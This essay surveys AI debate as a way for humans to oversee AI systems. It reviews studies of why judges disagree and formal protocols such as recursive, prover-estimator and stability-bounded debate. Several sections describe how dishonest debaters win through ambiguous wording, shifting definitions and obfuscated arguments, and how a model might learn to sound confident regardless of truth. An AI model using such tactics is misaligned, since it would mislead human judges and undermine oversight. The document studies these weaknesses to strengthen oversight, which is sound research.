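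In a similar experiment, reported in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans to rate their belief in each claim on a seven-point scale and the quality of a 75-word argument for or against it on a six-point scale. Each extra point of belief raised the rating of an argument for the claim by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. Across the whole belief scale, this is a difference of about 1.95 points, which is larger than the biggest difference between types of argument (1.45 points, between good arguments and appeals to authority).

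The same group repeated the task with 112 people in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, but belief still made a difference of up to 1.2 points, compared with 0.68 points between good arguments and internally inconsistent ones. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

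The effect could be larger in a debate, because the judge compares two arguments and belief raises one rating while lowering the other. On the 2024 averages, the gap between the two ratings changes by 0.65 points for each point of belief. A good argument has a 1.45-point advantage over an appeal to authority. That advantage disappears for a judge whose belief lies about 2.2 points towards the side that appeals to authority, on a scale that extends three points either way from neutral. This estimate is rough because participants rated single arguments and never saw the other side reply.

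Rewriting the arguments would probably not remove this effect. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite earlier research in which belief influenced people's judgments of syllogisms, whose validity depends only on their form, and of one-sentence arguments. A standard form could hardly have made those arguments simpler. Listing premises might still help a judge who has strong views about the conclusion but none about the premises.

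Choosing questions on which judges have no opinion avoids the problem, but excludes many of the controversial questions on which people most want help. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate only partly corrected false starting beliefs. Replacing people with language models may not help either. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models rated bare assertions 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness when these matched their training, and rated well-made opposing arguments 1 or 2.

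### Ambiguous words and unstated premises

Two judges with the same beliefs may still be assessing different claims. In Irving and colleagues' example debate about a holiday, one reply is that an expedited passport takes two weeks. This reply works only if the trip is more than two weeks away, and judges may assume different dates. Single words and phrases can cause the same problem. English magistrates may refuse bail when there are "substantial grounds" for believing that a defendant would fail to return to court. One magistrate could take this to mean that the defendant is more likely than not to fail to return, and another that there is a serious risk of it.

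Readers may also fill gaps without noticing. In the 2024 experiment, the inconsistent arguments had a strong point against the conclusion between points in its favour. Participants rated them below good arguments but 0.66 points above appeals to authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues suggest that many people overlooked the contradiction because the surrounding evidence was strong. They also cite research in which readers made extra inferences to explain inconsistencies away. Two judges who make different inferences are assessing different arguments.

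A standard form is most likely to help when judges disagree about what an argument means. An explicit list of premises would show both judges what the argument assumes and let the opponent dispute those assumptions. It would also make it easier to notice a premise that counts against the conclusion. But someone has to choose how to fill in a missing premise or define an unclear term, and that choice can decide the debate. Even when judges agree on what an argument means, they may disagree about whether its premises are true.

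Debaters can also be ambiguous on purpose. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that dishonest debaters in earlier human studies could win this way.

### Different standards for winning

Judges who understand every argument the same way may still disagree about what should decide the winner. One may choose the answer she thinks is true, while another may reward the more persuasive case. A third may vote against a debater who misquoted a source, even if that debater's answer seems right.

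Judges may also differ over the burden of proof. Suppose two judges both think answer A has a probability of 0.6. A judge who picks the more likely answer will choose A, but one who thinks the debater defending A has to establish it to at least 0.75 will choose B. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a similar difference in criminal courts, where lenient judges may be more concerned about jailing people who would not have offended, and strict judges about releasing people who will offend.

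Sentencing in the United States shows how much professional judges can disagree when they are free to set their own standards. According to *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*, judges could adopt their own theory of punishment until the 1970s, usually within very wide legal limits. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical files on 20 representative defendants to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine.

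Judges still disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant in 12 of the 20 cases when the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case were left out, so a few unusual judges do not account for this result. In a postal embezzlement case, the published rankings imply that between 24 and 36 of 48 judges chose prison. Two of those judges drawn at random would therefore have agreed about prison between 49% and 62% of the time.

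The design depended on identical files. TRAC, which analyses American court records, compared 873 judges in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. These judges had sentenced 301,326 people between 2016 and 2020, and in half of the courthouses their median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more. But each judge had sentenced different defendants, so the comparison cannot fully separate differences between judges from differences between their cases.

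Partridge and Eldridge found that almost all judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. In a more recent study of bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, which a lower threshold alone would not explain. Giving debate judges a common burden of proof might therefore leave much of their disagreement in place, because it would mainly correct for some judges being harsher than others.

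Partridge and Eldridge also tested features that judges might weigh differently, such as heroin addiction or whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. Judges disagreed about some of them, but this had no noticeable effect on the overall spread of sentences. Regular consultation did not seem to produce a shared approach either. Judges in one New York district normally discussed each sentence with two colleagues, yet they differed substantially when deciding the experimental cases alone.

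Some differences between AI debate and sentencing should make it easier for debate judges to agree. A debate judge usually chooses between two answers, one of which is correct in experiments, while a sentencing judge chooses from many possible penalties and has no correct one to check against. Other differences should make agreement harder. The court judges were professionals and read a probation officer's report, while debate judges often have no special training and read arguments written to persuade them. Partridge and Eldridge thought that judges had probably taken less care over paper cases than over real ones, which may have exaggerated their disagreement. However, the spread was similar when they looked only at experienced judges and familiar offences.

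Even when arguments are rewritten, judges still need a common instruction on what to reward, including the question, the burden of proof and whether misconduct counts. A standard form could include that instruction, but its effect would come from the instruction rather than the rewriting.

### Order, length and style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, list ways presentation might influence a debate judge, including speaking order, length, confidence, emotional framing and the speaker's apparent credibility. They propose recording such features alongside each verdict and the judge's reasons, but they do not measure the effects. The experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review offer some support from the courts, including evidence that professional judges are susceptible to anchoring (giving too much weight to an initial number or piece of information)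 and to how a choice is framed.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) reports 3,000 human plausibility ratings on matters of common sense. Average ratings rose when people read a language model's rationale in favour and fell when they read one against. A judge who pays more attention to one side of a debate could therefore reach a different verdict from one who reads both sides equally closely. The result does not show how much of the effect came from the rationales' style and how much from their content.

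Arguments that are easier to follow are not always more persuasive. In the 2024 experiment, the appeals to authority were easier to follow than the inconsistent arguments, but participants rated the appeals lower. Length cannot explain the difference, because every argument had 75 words.

Style may also carry useful information. AISI notes that people can judge whether an expert is trustworthy from tone, confidence and crispness, even without sharing the expertise. A model trained to win debates could learn to sound confident whether or not it was right, which would make these cues less reliable. Rewriting every argument in the same plain style would stop debaters from exploiting the cues, but it would also remove any information they still carried.

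The way a debate is presented can make judges agree as well as disagree. Suppose a debate is evenly matched and every judge has an 80% chance of choosing whoever speaks first. Two judges agree with probability 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²) if they read the debaters in the same order, and 0.32 if they read them in opposite orders. Showing everyone the same order would raise agreement without improving the verdicts. Removing the bias would lower agreement between judges who read the same order from 0.68 to 0.50, so a standard form that removes a shared bias may make judges look less consistent.

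Rewriting arguments can equalise their length and remove expressions of certainty. One argument still has to come first, but researchers can show each order to half of the judges and compare their verdicts.

### Limited attention and change between occasions

One judge may also decide the same case differently on two occasions. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, studied English magistrates' bail decisions. Most magistrates were somewhat inconsistent in their own decisions, and all departed from the most common decision in some cases. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, the magistrates saw seven cases twice, with only the name changed. More than two-thirds decided at least one of them differently the second time, and experience made no difference.

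Although two-thirds of the magistrates were inconsistent, the share of decisions that changed could be much lower. If each inconsistent magistrate changed only one of the seven decisions, about 10% of all the repeated decisions would have changed. If every repeated case had the same independent chance of a different decision, a chance of about 15% would be enough to make two-thirds of the magistrates inconsistent. Some magistrates may also have recognised the repeated cases, which would have made them look more consistent than they were.

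Limited attention can also explain some disagreement between magistrates. Dhami compared models that weigh and combine all the available information with a simpler rule, in which a magistrate checks a few facts and decides on the basis of one. The simpler rule predicted magistrates' decisions better. Some relied on factors named in bail law, while others relied on facts about the defendant or on considerations of crime control that they did not report as influential. Two magistrates could therefore read the same file but base their decisions on different parts of it. The magistrates were all highly confident, so discarding uncertain decisions would have removed little of the inconsistency.

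Bail is closer to AI debate than sentencing is, because the prosecution and defence argue opposing sides and the decision depends partly on predicting what the defendant will do. But magistrates have three options (release, release with conditions, or custody), and nobody can observe what a defendant in custody would have done if released.

Debate researchers could run a similar test using small changes that should not matter. AISI has called for such experiments because methods for supervising AI systems can fail if a small change in the input produces a very different result.

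A standard form could help judges find the disputed point in a long transcript. But listing every premise may make an argument longer, and a tired judge may skip some of it. Standardising arguments also cannot prevent fatigue or stop a judge from weighing the same words differently a week later.

### Evidence that supports more than one verdict

Judges sometimes disagree because they started with different beliefs and the evidence is not strong enough to bring them to the same answer. Suppose the evidence in a debate is three times as likely to appear if answer A is right as if answer B is. A judge who began with a probability of 50% for A should finish at 75%, while one who began at 20% should finish at 43%. Both gave the evidence the same weight and updated correctly, but they choose different answers.

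Some of the influence of prior belief may therefore be reasonable. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues make this point about their own results and cite a Bayesian model (one that combines prior beliefs with new evidence) in which beliefs should affect how strong an argument seems. People are right to be suspicious of a surprising argument against something they have good reason to believe. Prior belief is a problem when they had no good reason for it or give it too much weight.

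Magistrates' bail decisions offer indirect evidence that borderline cases produce more disagreement. *Conditional bail decision making magistrates court* found that magistrates disagreed more, and were less confident, in cases involving release with conditions. These cases were probably less clear-cut, because conditional release falls between full release and custody. But a middle option can also produce more disagreement because there are alternatives on either side, so one magistrate may prefer full release and another custody.

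Putting arguments in a standard form might show judges exactly where the uncertainty lies, but it cannot supply missing evidence, so they could still reach different verdicts. A procedure that made all of them choose the same answer would only hide how close the debate was.

Prior belief, limited attention and real uncertainty limit how much rewriting can achieve.

| Cause | Likely effect on agreement | Could rewriting the argument help? |
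|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Lower when judges start on opposite sides; higher when they share a belief, even a false one | Probably little, since belief also affects judgments of very short arguments |
| Ambiguous words and unstated premises | Lower when judges fill the gaps differently | Yes, if the rewriting keeps the intended meaning |
| Different standards for winning | Lower, especially in close debates | Not by itself; judges need common instructions |
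| Order, length and style | Higher when all judges respond alike; otherwise lower | Yes for length and style; order needs balancing across judges |
| Limited attention and change between occasions | Lower, both between judges and for one judge over time | Partly, if it makes the key point easier to find |
| Real uncertainty | Lower, often for good reason | No, though it may show where the uncertainty lies |

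## Debate rules that narrow what the judge must decide

Debate researchers have developed their own kind of standardisation, which changes the rules of the debate rather than the wording of the arguments, so that the judge has a smaller and clearer question to answer. For example, a judge could make a mistake at many points when deciding whether a long physics argument is sound, but is very unlikely to make one when deciding whether 7 is the only prime number from 6 to 10.

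### Pinning down what a debater means

In 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people to find rules under which the honest side reliably wins. They used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which confuse most people but need little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and because a large effect takes fewer debates to detect.

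Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, raised new ones and kept returning to their most persuasive point. Some framed the problem misleadingly and then supported that framing with statements that were individually true.

The team responded with recursive debate. Each debater supports an answer with subclaims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one of the disputed subclaims. This repeats until the dispute is small, and the judge decides only who won the last round.

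Recursion made ambiguous wording more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose she claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She splits this into "three primes between 0 and 5" and "two primes between 5 and 10". She lists 2, 3 and 5 if her opponent challenges the first subclaim, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Each list is correct under some reading of "between", and a judge who sees only one of them can't tell that she counted 5 twice.

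Here the honest debater could ask what "between" means. The physics debates were harder because debaters had only 250 characters to explain unfamiliar concepts. In one, "the iceberg's displacement" could include or exclude the air bubble, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument under attack.

The team added cross-examination to address this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to what followed. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second subclaim is false and the honest debater challenges it. If the copy includes 5 in both ranges, the ranges overlap and the two counts no longer add up to the total. If copies contradict each other, the honest debater quotes their answers to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little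 of the judge's time.

Researchers can copy an AI system but not a person, so with human debaters the team relied on good faith. When someone's definition had shifted, they went back to the earlier round, fixed the definition and replayed the debate from there. They thought cross-examination helped but gave no figures for how much.

They also required judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so one proven lie decided the debate, and anything both debaters accepted counted as true. This removes a source of disagreement that remained in Michael and colleagues' debates, where judges did not have to punish every exposed lie.

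### Recursive debate and obfuscated arguments

Recursion can shrink a dispute to a small factual question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a computer program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder traces the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version is running, and two judges would rarely disagree about that.

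Other disputes end in a matter of opinion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a review of research on caffeine and learning whose instructions exclude studies with "clear methodological flaws". A debate about the review might narrow to whether one study's flaw is clear. This is far easier to decide than whether caffeine helps students, but judges can still disagree. Debaters also influence which question the judge must decide. If judges would agree on 95% of the steps in an argument, a debater with a weak case has an incentive to steer the dispute towards the 5% on which they would differ.

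A simpler protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids recursion. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, but the first debater has to write every step. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person can follow each one only when it is broken into 1,000 smaller steps. The full argument then has a million steps. With recursion, the debater writes the first 1,000, the opponent picks one, and the debater expands only that one, for a total of 2,000.

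Having the judge decide a single step works only if the opponent picks the right one. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that something is wrong but neither can find where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime. But to refute the argument, the honest debater must choose a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

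Suppose a dishonest debater splits each claim into ten subclaims, only one of which contains the flaw, and the opponent has to guess which. After six rounds, the opponent will reach the flaw in about one debate in a million. In the others, every judge could correctly accept the final subclaim, which is true, and the dishonest debater would still win.

Barnes, on the OpenAI team, ran into this problem while playing both sides of a physics debate. Barnes was fairly sure that an argument based on Bernoulli's principle was wrong but could not say which part.

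### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be correct, and Alice earns a small reward that rises with that probability. Alice then splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. She chooses one subclaim for the next round and says whether his estimate of it is too high, too low or about right.

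In the next round, Bob's estimates for the smaller subclaims imply a new probability for the subclaim Alice chose. If that probability has moved in the direction she named, she gains and he loses by the size of the change. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the implied probability. The stakes grow each round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and correcting himself later.

Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for her original claim to hold, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the original claim a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so she can show that Bob was wrong by only one percentage point, and she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

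The main theorem covers much more complicated cases. It shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward and takes a comparable amount of computation. But the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, because he may need to track every combination of true and false, so the number has to stay small. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a false answer may still win on some of them.

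### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick. Even if all 100 of Alice's subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for each subclaim is then off by only one percentage point, even though he is denying a true overall claim. An honest Alice would gain too little from correcting him.

To rule this out, the protocol requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the judgments of subclaims must not overturn the answer. Write z for the answers given to the subclaims, z* for the correct ones and f for the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

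P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(f(z) ≠ f(z*)) ≤ ρε.

The errors may be coordinated in the most damaging way possible. In the example with 100 subclaims, each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 100. This is the corrected condition; a July 2026 revision of the paper acknowledges an error in the original main theorem.

Alice's argument needs to be stable only when she is honest. Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but Alice may be unable to win with a true one. The requirement could exclude mathematical proofs, where one wrong line invalidates the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical subclaims and using debate for less exact ones. Alice can also make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and taking a vote. This is safe only if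 the pieces are sufficiently independent, and the protocol does not check that they are.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use stability more directly. In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the assumption fails this test. If Alice claims two-thirds of the papers, at least a quarter of those claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a lie by checking one paper at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false claim could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50.

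The table applies their definition to arguments with 99 subclaims.

| Rule for accepting the claim | Subclaims Alice says are true | False ones needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Li and colleagues' protocol sets a maximum value for ρ. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and if it is above the limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The debate continues on that subclaim, and after d rounds the judge answers a single question.

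If Alice's original answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error, so over d rounds she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64, and 191 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, and Bob's method works against any strategy.

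Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol could do much better under the same assumptions. A checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 0.9ρᵈ human judgments, or 58 in this example. They call the protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each particular argument and the protocol comes close to it.

### What inconsistent verdicts would do to the guarantees

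Both protocols model the judge as a function that returns one fixed answer to each question. Real judges would sometimes give different answers to the same question, and the protocols' guarantees are sensitive to this because each run of the debate reveals very little.

If the judge in the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds answers the last question wrongly 5% of the time, at random, an honest Alice loses 5% of her debates. A dishonest Alice whose lie reaches the judge once in 64 debates loses 6.4% (1/64 × 0.95 + 63/64 × 0.05). A single defeat no longer proves that Alice lied, since an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least once in 191 debates. Telling the two apart by how often they lose, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take roughly 2,900 debates.

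Asking nine people the last question in each debate and taking a majority vote would take less work. If each person is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of losing even one of the 191 debates. This requires about 1,700 verdicts, and it would not work if the judges shared the same mistake. So a narrow question needs more consistent judges than a broad one, unless it is so much easier that they almost never get it wrong.

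In prover-estimator debate, Alice could also exploit randomness in the judge's verdicts. With the same ρ and number of rounds, her reward for a correct original answer is at most 1/256, while her reward in the last round can be as high as 1. Suppose Bob assigns 100% probability to a true subclaim that the judge rejects 5% of the time. If Alice says his estimate is too high, she gets an average reward of 0.05, about 13 times the maximum for a correct original answer. Bob can prevent this by predicting 95%, but he is then learning to predict the judge's verdicts instead of the truth.

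Doubly-efficient debate allows for random verdicts. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the debater who writes out the argument can predict the probability that a judge would say yes at each step. The two debaters then use that probability to generate a random answer and continue. If the opponent disputes a prediction, the protocol tests it by collecting repeated human answers. If the true probability is 70%, it takes about 80 independent answers to estimate it to within ten percentage points. One person could not give 80 independent answers to the same question, so they would have to come from different people. The test would also only measure how often people say yes, so if many people made the same mistake, a prediction that matched their answers would still pass.

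### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by the number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must read. They call the minimum the debate query complexity. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, gives the number of a step he says is wrong. The judge reads that number and three more bits, for the step's output and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits for a calculation with m steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

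Their main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and they put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for any problem in which every bit of the input matters. In practice, the number also depends on the length of the checking procedure, but the same formula would still give only about 43 bits for a procedure of a trillion steps.

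These tasks are much simpler than the ones human judges usually face. Most of the bits only specify where to look, and software could do the lookup. The theorem also requires the judge to read every bit correctly. If each of 23 readings had an independent 1% chance of error, all of them would be right only 79% of the time, and one misread digit in Bob's number would make the judge check the wrong step. A separate result covers judges who choose at random which bits to read, but it also assumes that they read without mistakes.

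The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find any flaw in an argument, so obfuscated arguments cannot arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems more realistic debaters, questions that need human value judgments, and experiments with real language models.

### Tests with people

There is very little evidence on how people would judge under these rules. The OpenAI team tried recursion and cross-examination mainly among themselves, changing the rules as they went. AISI lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination as open work and notes that more recent human experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination. A replication needs careful design because nobody can fully reproduce a person's earlier state of mind.

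AISI's agenda also describes prover-estimator debate as untested and calls for a trial with human participants. The small-change experiments it proposes would also help here, since researchers may be unable to prove stability. They could reword the last subclaim without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change.

The same trials could measure consistency with little extra work. Researchers could give one group of judges only the final question from each debate and another group the whole transcript, with several people in each group judging every debate. Comparing kappa between the groups would show whether narrowing the question makes judges agree more. They would also need to check whether the final verdict matched the correct answer to the original question, because when an argument is obfuscated, judges can agree perfectly on a subclaim that does not matter.

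## Reconstructing an argument step by step

Debate rules can narrow the question the judge must decide, but they leave the arguments in the debaters' own words. In argument reconstruction, an analyst rewrites a passage as an explicit list of premises and a conclusion, adding any premises the speaker relied on but did not state. Philosophers teach the method in critical-thinking courses, and Brun and Betz, in *Analysing practical argumentation*, recommend it for policy decisions with a lot of complexity and uncertainty.

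### From a passage to a list

*DeepA2* (Betz and Richardson, 2021) gives an example argument about psychology experiments on animals: either the animal is not like us, in which case there is no reason to do the experiment, or it is like us, in which case we should not do to it what would be outrageous to do to a person.

The analyst first looks for the conclusion. The speaker never states it, but both halves of the passage suggest that the experiment is wrong. The analyst then lists the stated premises, one from each half, and removes rhetoric such as the word "outrageous".

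Next, the analyst fixes the meaning of key terms. "Like us" could mean having a similar brain or being able to suffer, and it has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means the first in one premise and the second in the other, an animal with a similar brain that could not suffer would escape both. With one meaning throughout, the list is:

1. If the animal is unlike us, the experiment is wrong.
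2. If the animal is like us, the experiment is wrong.
3. Therefore, the experiment is wrong.

The analyst now tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This one is valid because every animal is either like us or not. Its premises may still be false, so someone who rejects the conclusion can dispute either of them. When an argument is invalid, the analyst adds a missing premise or rewords an existing one, checks the result against the passage and tests it again.

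*Interpreting Arguments* breaks this kind of method into rules detailed enough for classroom use. Brun (2014) describes reconstruction as less orderly, because its tasks affect one another and serve goals that partly conflict. He therefore proposes reflective equilibrium, in which the analyst adjusts judgments and principles until they fit together.

Betz and Richardson name two of these goals. The list should be logically sound in form and should account for what the speaker said. The animal example shows how these goals can conflict. The speaker said there was no reason to experiment on an animal unlike us, but the first premise is that doing so is wrong. A pointless experiment could waste money without being wrong. An analyst who kept the speaker's wording would have to add another premise, such as that it is wrong to experiment on an animal without a reason.

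When a passage can be read in more than one way, analysts commonly follow the principle of charity and choose the strongest and most plausible reading, since refuting a weak version of an argument proves little. But an analyst who is too charitable replaces a bad argument with a good one. In a debate used for training, the debater would then be rewarded for the analyst's work.

### Two ways to complete the same argument

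The argument "The bridge is unsafe because it is built of batch-7 steel" has one premise and a conclusion, with nothing to connect them. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme.

The smallest addition is "If this bridge is built of batch-7 steel, it is unsafe." This makes the argument valid, but it only repeats that the conclusion follows from the premise. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) describes two alternatives. The philosopher David Hitchcock generalises the "if" sentence, which could become "Every bridge built of batch-7 steel is unsafe." Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst also want a more informative premise, and they take into account that the speaker chose this particular argument.

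The premise can be generalised to different degrees. It could cover only bridges of the same design, every bridge made of the steel, or every structure made of it. *The Problem of Missing Premises* considers a policy of generalising as far as context and plausibility allow. It also raises the objection that people who argue this way are unaware of leaving anything out, so there may be no gap to fill.

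*Enthymemes* (2010) describes the most popular approach as making the smallest change that repairs the argument, but rejects this view. In *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, Oswald (2016) looks for criteria for reconstructing arguments in what listeners can take a speaker to be committed to.

Now suppose two analysts complete the bridge argument. The first writes:

1. This bridge is built of batch-7 steel.
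2. Every bridge built of batch-7 steel is unsafe.
3. Therefore, this bridge is unsafe.

The second writes:

1. This bridge is built of batch-7 steel.
2. Batch-7 steel fails in severe cold.
3. This bridge meets severe cold.
4. Therefore, this bridge is unsafe.

The second list is not yet strictly valid, because it lacks the premise that a bridge is unsafe if its steel fails in conditions the bridge is exposed to. Few people would dispute this premise, but even if the analyst adds it, the two lists are still open to different rebuttals.

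| Opponent's reply | Effect on the first list | Effect on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| A batch-7 bridge in a warm port is safe | Contradicts the premise about every bridge | Contradicts nothing |
| This bridge never meets severe cold | Contradicts nothing | Contradicts the premise about this bridge's climate |
| Batch-7 steel holds in severe cold | Contradicts nothing | Contradicts the premise about the steel |

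If the opponent mentions only the bridge in the warm port, a judge reading the first list sees that one of its premises is false. The bridge could still be unsafe for some other reason, but if the debate has offered none, the judge may well choose "safe". A judge reading the second list sees an argument that the reply does not affect and chooses "unsafe", so the two judges can disagree without either making a mistake in reasoning.

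By comparing the two lists, the judges would see that they disagree about what the speaker meant and about whether cold matters. To settle these questions, they would have to ask the speaker and look at evidence about the steel.

Judges given the first list might all choose "safe", and judges given the second might all choose "unsafe". One of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong, and the rewriter could cause it deliberately or by accident.

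A charitable reader would prefer the second list because the safe bridge in the warm port does not refute it. However, that list assumes the speaker knew something about cold, which she may not have. Perhaps she had only heard that other batch-7 bridges had closed.

### DeepA2

Betz and Richardson built DeepA2 to automate reconstruction with a language model. They needed many texts paired with correct reconstructions, so they used software to generate valid arguments from templates. The software then turned each argument into a passage by leaving out some premises or conclusions, adding irrelevant sentences and paraphrasing the rest. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on these pairs and tested it on passages about other subjects.

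The model learned 21 small tasks, such as picking out the stated reasons, listing the premises and translating a premise into logical notation. The researchers then combined the tasks in different orders. In one sequence, the model lists the premises directly from the passage. In another, which imitates how people reread a difficult text, the model writes a first list, uses it to look for reasons and conclusions in the passage, and then writes the list again. The second sequence did better on difficult passages.

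A theorem prover, software that checks whether one formula follows from others, tested the reconstructions for validity. About 70% were valid. For almost every passage, at least one of 16 sequences produced a valid reconstruction, so a system could generate several and keep a valid one.

But a list chosen for its validity may not be faithful to the passage. When the model's conclusion differed from the one the researchers had started with, 68% of its arguments were still valid. Betz and Richardson treat this as evidence that the model can cope with passages that have several acceptable reconstructions. The same result could arise if the model sometimes wrote a valid argument for a conclusion that the passage did not support.

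They give two acceptable reconstructions of a short passage against destroying human embryos. The first has the premises that killing innocent human beings is impermissible and that an embryo is one. The second has the premise that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, then so is killing an embryo. An opponent of the first can dispute whether an embryo is an innocent human being, while an opponent of the second has to dispute the whole conditional. As with the bridge, the choice of reconstruction affects what the debate is about.

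Disagreement between reconstructions may be useful. In another test, the original arguments were more likely to be valid when different sequences produced similar reconstructions. Simple classifiers using this similarity and other measurements predicted whether the original conclusion followed, with accuracy 10% above the random baseline. That is too weak to settle a verdict, but conflicting reconstructions could prompt a person to reread the passage.

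DeepA2 worked on short, isolated texts. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it could not check whether a premise it supplied was plausible or matched the author's other views. It also could not assess an argument's role in a wider debate, so a human reader would have to do all three.

### Checking validity and faithfulness in a loop

Later systems use larger language models and check their own output. *ReviewScore* (2025) introduced an engine for reconstructing criticisms in scientific peer reviews. Every list it produced was valid, and human annotators rated the lists' faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that this engine often distorted arguments from politics, law and everyday life, for instance by turning an inductive argument into a deductive one.

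Their replacement, called GAAR, has six stages:

1. A language model looks for fallacies, because an argument with a formal fallacy should not become valid when rewritten.
2. The model writes a list of premises and a conclusion, using descriptions of different types of argument as a guide.
3. The model translates the list into logical formulas.
4. A solver looks for a way to make all the premises true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the list is valid, and the solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion needs.
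5. The model translates the remaining formulas back into English.
6. A language-model judge compares the result with the original and checks that the premises are accurate, that no essential premise is missing and that none is unnecessary.

If the list fails either check, the model tries again with feedback. Formal fallacies skip the validity check.

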